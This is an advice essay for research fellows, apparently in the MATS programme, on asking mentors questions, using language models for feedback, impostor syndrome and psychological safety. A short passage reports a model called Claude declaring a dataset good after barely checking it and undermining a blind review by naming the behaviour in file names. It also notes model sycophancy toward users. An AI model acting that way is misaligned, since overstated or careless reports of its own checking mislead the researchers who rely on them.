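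Models can also miss a false belief embedded in a question, even when they have the information to correct it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) cites research with this finding, and other work suggesting that models' tendency to agree with users harms less knowledgeable students while benefiting more knowledgeable ones. Fellows should therefore tell a mentor their guess, but first ask a model the bare question, such as what a probe's accuracy can establish. They can then test the guess separately with Nanda's trick, which is to present it as someone else's claim that seems a bit off and ask for help writing a critique. Because this invites criticism, the model may report faults that aren't there, so fellows still have to judge whether each one is real.

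How fellows use a model also seems to affect how much they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 of a standard deviation. The gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when their access ended. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so better learners may simply have preferred explanations.

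*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles, where learning was more closely related to how much independent reasoning people kept doing than to how often they asked for help. So a fellow who needs to understand probes should ask for an explanation or a hint and write the first version of the code alone. For a plotting script, they can just use the AI's code.

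In Kane's experience, models were less reliable at checking research. Claude would call a dataset good after barely looking at it, and Kane would check by hand and find that many examples did not show the intended behaviour. When Kane asked for a blind review, Claude often put the name of the behaviour in the file name the reviewer saw. These problems date from early 2026, but they are a good reason to bring a mentor raw examples and not just a model's assessment that the data are fine.

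Other fellows can better answer questions about people and unpublished work. A friend with the same mentor can predict the mentor's questions, and Chua found it useful to have such a friend point out unclear terms on his slides. For questions about a paper, Kane could usually find one of its authors on the MATS Slack. Evans often prefers to ask someone slightly less knowledgeable than the most senior expert, because that person can answer most questions and asking them spreads the work around.

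Matt Ringel, a network architect at the internet company Akamai, described a rule for how long to try alone. According to College Info Geek, stuck employees had to spend another 15 minutes on the problem, documenting every aspect of it, and then had to ask someone. In *The 30-minute rule and how to ask for help* (2025), Andrew Heiss gives his students half an hour. Alex Tamkin's *Tips for Success as a New Researcher* recommends asking the mentor how long to try, and notes that some would say 20 minutes.

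Ringel's rule is a reasonable default until the mentor sets a different time limit, because the notes from those 15 minutes already contain much of what a good question needs. It works well for bugs and unfamiliar terms, and the mentee can ask someone other than the mentor. Open research problems need more time, so Nanda's limits for the exploration stage fit them better. But he warns against waiting until you are completely stuck, or have progress to report, before asking for another meeting.

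## Why mentees stay silent, and what mentors do about it

A mentee may know that a question would save time and still not ask it. Some mentees wrongly believe that everyone else understands. Others believe that they are less able than people think and that a basic question would reveal this. Mentees often hold both beliefs, but each needs a different correction.

### Believing that everyone else understands

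*When Social Comparison Goes Awry* (Miller and McFarland, 2024; chapter first published in 1991) describes a professor who pauses during a complex lecture to ask for questions. The students are bewildered but look composed, and they glance around to see how their classmates are reacting. Nobody raises a hand, for fear of embarrassment, and each student concludes that the others have understood.

Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a mistaken belief that members of a group share about what the others think or feel. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review by Dale Miller, describes an experiment that he and McFarland published in 1987. Participants received a confusing assignment and could ask the experimenter to clarify it. Some admitted that they hadn't asked because they were afraid of embarrassment, but they thought the other participants hadn't asked because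 they weren't confused.

The review doesn't report how large this difference was, and a single assignment in a psychology experiment is very different from twelve weeks of research. But the result suggests that people can explain their own silence differently from the same silence in others.

The review offers two reasons for this. People feel their own embarrassment but not anyone else's, so they come to think it affects them more than others. They also overestimate how much of their inner state shows, which Miller and McFarland called the illusion of transparency. A confused student thinks they look confused, sees calm faces, and concludes that the others feel different.

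This illusion can also mislead a mentee alone with a mentor. Miller's review notes that people overestimate how clearly they communicate when they try to be subtle. A fellow who says "okay, I think so" after a pause may think they have signalled their confusion, while the mentor hears agreement. Mentors can make the same mistake, since managers overestimate how clear their negative feedback is. A mentor who says "you might want to think about controls" may think they have rejected the experiment.

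Pluralistic ignorance requires a group, so it explains silence in stream meetings, talks and reading groups better than in individual check-ins. It could also affect two fellows who share a check-in, as in Nanda's stream. Each might see the other nod at "activation patching" and assume that the other can explain it. They could discover that neither can by talking afterwards, if one of them is willing to admit being lost.

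Philosophers disagree about whether the silent student is being unreasonable. Bjerring and colleagues (2014) argue that such a student often has good grounds for mistakenly believing that everyone else understands, because the way the others behave may outweigh the possibility that they are pretending too. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* responds by comparing the student to a shopper who sees a table that looks red, then reads on the price tag that the shop sometimes uses coloured lights. The shopper has no proof that the light is red, but should stop drawing conclusions about the table's colour. Students likewise know that at least one person's silence, their own, is misleading, so they should suspend judgement about whether their classmates understand.

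Silence in a room is weak evidence that everyone else understands. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten fellows attend a talk and each confused fellow has a 10% chance of asking a question. If one fellow is confused and the other nine are too, the chance that none of the nine asks is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39%. If none of the nine is confused, they are certain to stay silent. A confused fellow who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the silence should still think there is a 28% chance that everyone else is confused (0.39 divided by 1.39). If confused fellows ask only 2% of the time, that chance rises to 45%.

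*The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* acknowledges that even someone who reasons this way and suspends judgement might hide their confusion, because they aren't sure that others share it. Spending more time with the cohort won't necessarily help either. Miller's review points out that meeting more people corrects a false impression only if those people show what they really think.

A cohort's most visible members can also give a false impression of the whole group. The review describes groups whose most vocal members held unusually strong views, so everyone else misjudged what the group believed. By analogy, a fellow who mostly sees confident Slack messages and finished presentations will probably overestimate how much the typical fellow knows, even if nobody is pretending.

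### Believing that one is a fraud

Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes introduced the term "impostor phenomenon" in a 1978 paper about high-achieving women, using it for the inner experience of feeling like an intellectual phony. Despite their academic and professional success, the women believed they were not really bright and had fooled anyone who thought otherwise. People now usually call it impostor syndrome, although it is not a recognised psychiatric diagnosis.

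Estimates of how common impostor syndrome is vary so much that they are of little use for judging any particular group. Bravata and colleagues (2020) reviewed 62 studies and found rates from 9% to 82%, depending largely on the questionnaire and the cutoff score. On Clance's commonly used questionnaire, people rate 20 statements from 1 to 5, so total scores run from 20 to 100. A study that counts everyone above 40 will find many more cases than one that counts only those above 80.

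Nanda tells researchers that impostor syndrome is common, that they should expect dead ends and failed hypotheses, and that their standards are probably too high. The junior people who told Akash they weren't smart enough may have had impostor syndrome, though some may just have been modest or may have judged their ability correctly.

Luisa Rodriguez describes the effect on research in an article for 80,000 Hours (2022). As a research assistant to the philosopher William MacAskill, she put off showing him her drafts for months and missed his feedback when it would have been most useful. In an earlier research job, she added so many caveats to her reports that no one could tell what she thought, so readers couldn't discover that she didn't know what she was talking about.

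Success made this worse, because she felt that with each new internship or job she had fooled more people, in roles where more was at stake. Passing a competitive selection process may not reassure a fellow with similar feelings, and may even make them feel that they now have more to hide. Learning that their partner is confused too may not help either, since the fellow can attribute the partner's confusion to a hard paper and their own to not belonging there.

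Rodriguez and her therapist concluded that the habits she used to protect herself were also preserving the belief. When she secretly worked long hours, for example, she could attribute any praise to the hours. So they planned small experiments in which she gave up one habit at a time. She shared an early outline, told her manager exactly how long a task had taken, and asked explicitly for negative feedback.

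Some of the feedback was painful, including substantial criticism of her research ability. She concluded that she was a good but not phenomenal researcher, and very good at project management and data analysis. She could base career decisions on that assessment, but not on her general belief that she was a fraud.

Honest feedback can help even when it is mostly critical. If a mentor names two weaknesses that a fellow had already noticed, the fellow has some reason to trust their own calm assessment over their panic. But Rodriguez used to notice only the negative parts of a mixed review, and a fellow with the same habit could leave an honest conversation feeling worse. Her account is also one person's experience, and she had professional help throughout.

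A fellow can start more privately by asking a language model for feedback, using Nanda's trick of presenting the work as someone else's. Nanda warned Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the criticism can be brutal if you're emotionally invested in the work. He once received feedback with a section headed "Air of Arrogance". In a milder version, the fellow tells the model that they want to help the author but also be sensitive to the author's feelings. The feedback can improve a draft before the mentor sees it, but the fellow won't learn how the mentor reacts to an unfinished one.

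### When the feeling is accurate

*Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that people who feel like impostors are usually right. (LARP stands for live action role-playing, in which people act out characters.) Wentworth says the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio can look at a proposal and say which known obstacle it will have to overcome. The median person in machine learning, in Wentworth's view, adjusts a black box without a deep model of why things work in some cases and fail in others.

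Someone can therefore be as skilled as most of their colleagues and still be right that they don't know what they're doing. Wentworth thinks the claim that nobody knows what they're doing comforts such people but is false. He thinks the real problem is that people have to pretend to know, which leaves them little room to learn.

Wentworth presents this as a sometimes useful model that is probably not correct in general. When a reader asked about the basis for his view of the median researcher, he said it was mostly an overall impression from years of dealing with people in the field. But his argument doesn't depend on the median researcher being clueless. New fellows are there because they have a lot to learn, and some will know less than their mentors assume.

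A fellow doesn't have to settle whether the feeling is accurate before asking a question. "I don't know why we copy activations in this direction" is a specific gap that a mentor can fill in two minutes, whereas "I'm not good enough for this programme" is a judgement of the whole person that nobody can do anything about quickly. If the fellow is more capable than they feel, they may discover that the gap was small or that the mentor had to think about it too. If they really are behind, they have found something to learn. Wentworth similarly tells people who feel like impostors to see themselves as learning, and to ask lots of questions when an experiment fails mysteriously, until they know exactly what went wrong.

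He also observes that pretending to understand works well in most places because only people who understand a subject can tell who doesn't. It should work much less well on a mentor, who usually understands the subject.

But breaking the verdict into questions doesn't always work. Wentworth says people lack a general understanding of what works in their field and why, which he expects to take a few years to build. A fellow can't get that by asking a question, and may not know enough to say which parts are missing. A person with strong impostor feelings may also treat every gap they find as further proof of the verdict. Sometimes the gaps are so many and so basic that a mentor will reasonably conclude the fellow isn't ready for the project. The fellow may benefit from learning this early, when they can still choose an easier project, but they could lose an endorsement.

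### Drawing confusion out

Mentors can make it easier for mentees to reveal confusion. In his advice on teaching, Nanda warns that speakers often don't notice when their audience is confused. He suggests asking people to raise a hand high if an idea is clear and low if it is less clear, because most people will do that, while few respond to "does anyone have any questions?" Since everyone is asked to raise a hand, a confused person doesn't stand out by doing so. He also recommends asking a question that tests the main idea. When someone asks something odd, he tries to work out what they must be thinking for the question to make sense, since answering it literally may leave them confused.

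In *Socratic Persuasion*, Nanda (2025) describes how he breaks his argument into one to three key steps and turns each into a question before telling someone that their plan is flawed. If he has misunderstood the plan, or the other person has misunderstood something, he should get an unexpected answer early on. He can then ask why, restate the answer to check that he has understood it, and change his mind if necessary. He doesn't hide his opinion, and with someone he knows well he may simply say why he thinks the plan fails and ask what they think.

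In one of Nanda's fictional cases, a mentee proposes a seriously flawed project. If Nanda just explained the flaw, the mentee might feel bad, fail to follow the explanation, and be too uncomfortable to ask for clarification. Instead, he starts by paraphrasing the proposal, because a new mentee may be too intimidated to correct him if he confidently criticises something they never said. Then he asks about particular steps, such as how they would do one and how long it would take. If the mentee is excited about a result that may have a boring explanation, he describes that explanation and asks whether it seems plausible.

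The same method would have worked with the fellow who thought an accurate probe showed what a model uses. The mentor could have asked, "Suppose the model stored this information but never used it. How accurate would your probe be then?" The probe could be just as accurate, so a fellow who says the accuracy would drop reveals the mistake without having to know they were confused.

Asking a mentee to predict a result or walk through a step is a better check of understanding than asking a leading question. An intimidated mentee can answer "have you considered that the probe might have learned something else?" with a quick yes, even without understanding the question.

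A mentor's questions can also make a mentee feel worse. Nanda warns that they can seem like a status move, as if the mentor were patiently leading someone to the obvious. The mentee may have to think hard about their own mistakes and feel stupid, or spend the whole conversation suspecting criticism without being sure. He recommends that mentors say at the start that they doubt the plan will work and want to see if they can explain why. When a reader of *Socratic Persuasion* said that such questions would put him on guard against manipulation, Nanda replied that he and his mentees want the same thing, and that he would expect the method to work less well without mutual trust. His examples come from experience and imagination, and he does not compare the method with plain advice.

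A mentor's response to bad news probably affects what mentees report next time, and a constructive response gives them less reason to disguise a delay. In another of Nanda's cases, a mentee has spent a month on something that Nanda thinks should have taken a week. He asks them to break down where the time went, and accepts that the task may have been harder than he realised. If they could have gone faster, he asks what they will do differently and how they will notice if it happens again. He tries to keep the discussion on future work, and sometimes mentions similar mistakes that he or others have made.

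Negative results can be unpleasant to report even when mentors welcome them. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, Kane describes Thursday's progress meeting as the place where experiments went to die and be reborn, and found it very educational and a little soul-crushing. Kane's mentors also kept encouraging the team to move faster and be more ambitious, which helped Kane, but a fellow who already feels too slow could take it as a reason to hide a week without progress.

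### Research managers as go-betweens

MATS fellows can show their confusion to a research manager as well as to their mentor. Cameron Holmes, who became a research manager in London at the start of 2025, describes the work in *About my Job*, writing in a personal capacity and mostly about the extension phase. Holmes met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week to discuss progress, wellbeing, experiments and goals. The two also prepared for meetings with the mentor by discussing what the fellow was unsure about and what input the fellow needed.

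Holmes often didn't need a deep technical understanding of a project to help. A manager can ask what the fellow is least sure of and whether the mentor knows about it. A fellow who has said "I don't really know why we're doing this" once may find it easier to say again. But a manager who doesn't know the technique can't tell when a fellow's confident explanation of it is wrong. Holmes also had to make an effort to challenge fellows, because too much support and too little criticism early on can lead to uninformative experiments.

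Managers do pass some information on. Holmes says they can summarise meeting notes for mentors, with anything sensitive removed, and provide short progress updates. Managers in London also discussed difficult situations with one another in anonymised form, and their work helps MATS track how engaged participants are. It is some reassurance that, in Holmes's view, a manager's core responsibility is to the fellows, and that Holmes describes advocating for their interests.

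Still, "sensitive" leaves a lot to judgement. A fellow might consider not knowing a basic term sensitive, while the manager thinks the mentor needs to hear about it. Fellows who hope for an endorsement would do well to ask at the first meeting what the manager will share, with whom, and whether they can see the notes beforehand.

MATS staff have also discussed publicly whether managers should relay problems at all. A reader suggested that managers should stop writing reports for mentors as the programme goes on and instead help fellows write their own, because communicating well with a mentor is one of the most important soft skills in research. A staff member agreed that the skill matters but said fellows are extremely short of time in the main phase, so teaching it could take time from more direct help with their projects. They thought it might suit a workshop late in the main phase, or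 the extension, when fellows work more independently. Another said they already spent a fair amount of time preparing people to meet their supervisors, and used to have fellows edit the reports before they went out.

The last arrangement seems best for exposing confusion. A manager might write that a fellow is "unsure about the next experiment" when the fellow is unsure what the last one measured. The fellow can correct this by editing the summary, and in doing so practise describing a problem to a mentor. Having a manager relay problems is most useful for a fellow who would otherwise say nothing, but fellows won't have a research manager in most of their later jobs.

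### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) defines team psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. Asking for help and admitting a mistake are both such risks, since they can make a person look incompetent. The definition doesn't require team members to be close friends or to avoid criticising one another's work.

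Edmondson studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company, using interviews, observation and questionnaires. Teams that felt safer reported more learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors, and teams with more of this behaviour performed better. Her analysis supported a link between safety and performance through learning. Once she accounted for safety, a team's confidence in its own ability was not associated with learning behaviour. Safety was associated with coaching by the team leader and with support from the wider organisation, such as resources and information.

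This fits the view that mentors' own behaviour affects whether mentees speak up, and that making mentees more confident may not be enough. But the study was correlational, so it can't show that safety caused the learning. Teams that perform well may feel safer because they have fewer failures to explain. All the teams also came from one company, and they worked together in ways that a mentor and a fellow often don't. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week has little time to build this kind of shared belief, and the fellow may reasonably feel safe asking questions but still worry about the mentor's reference.
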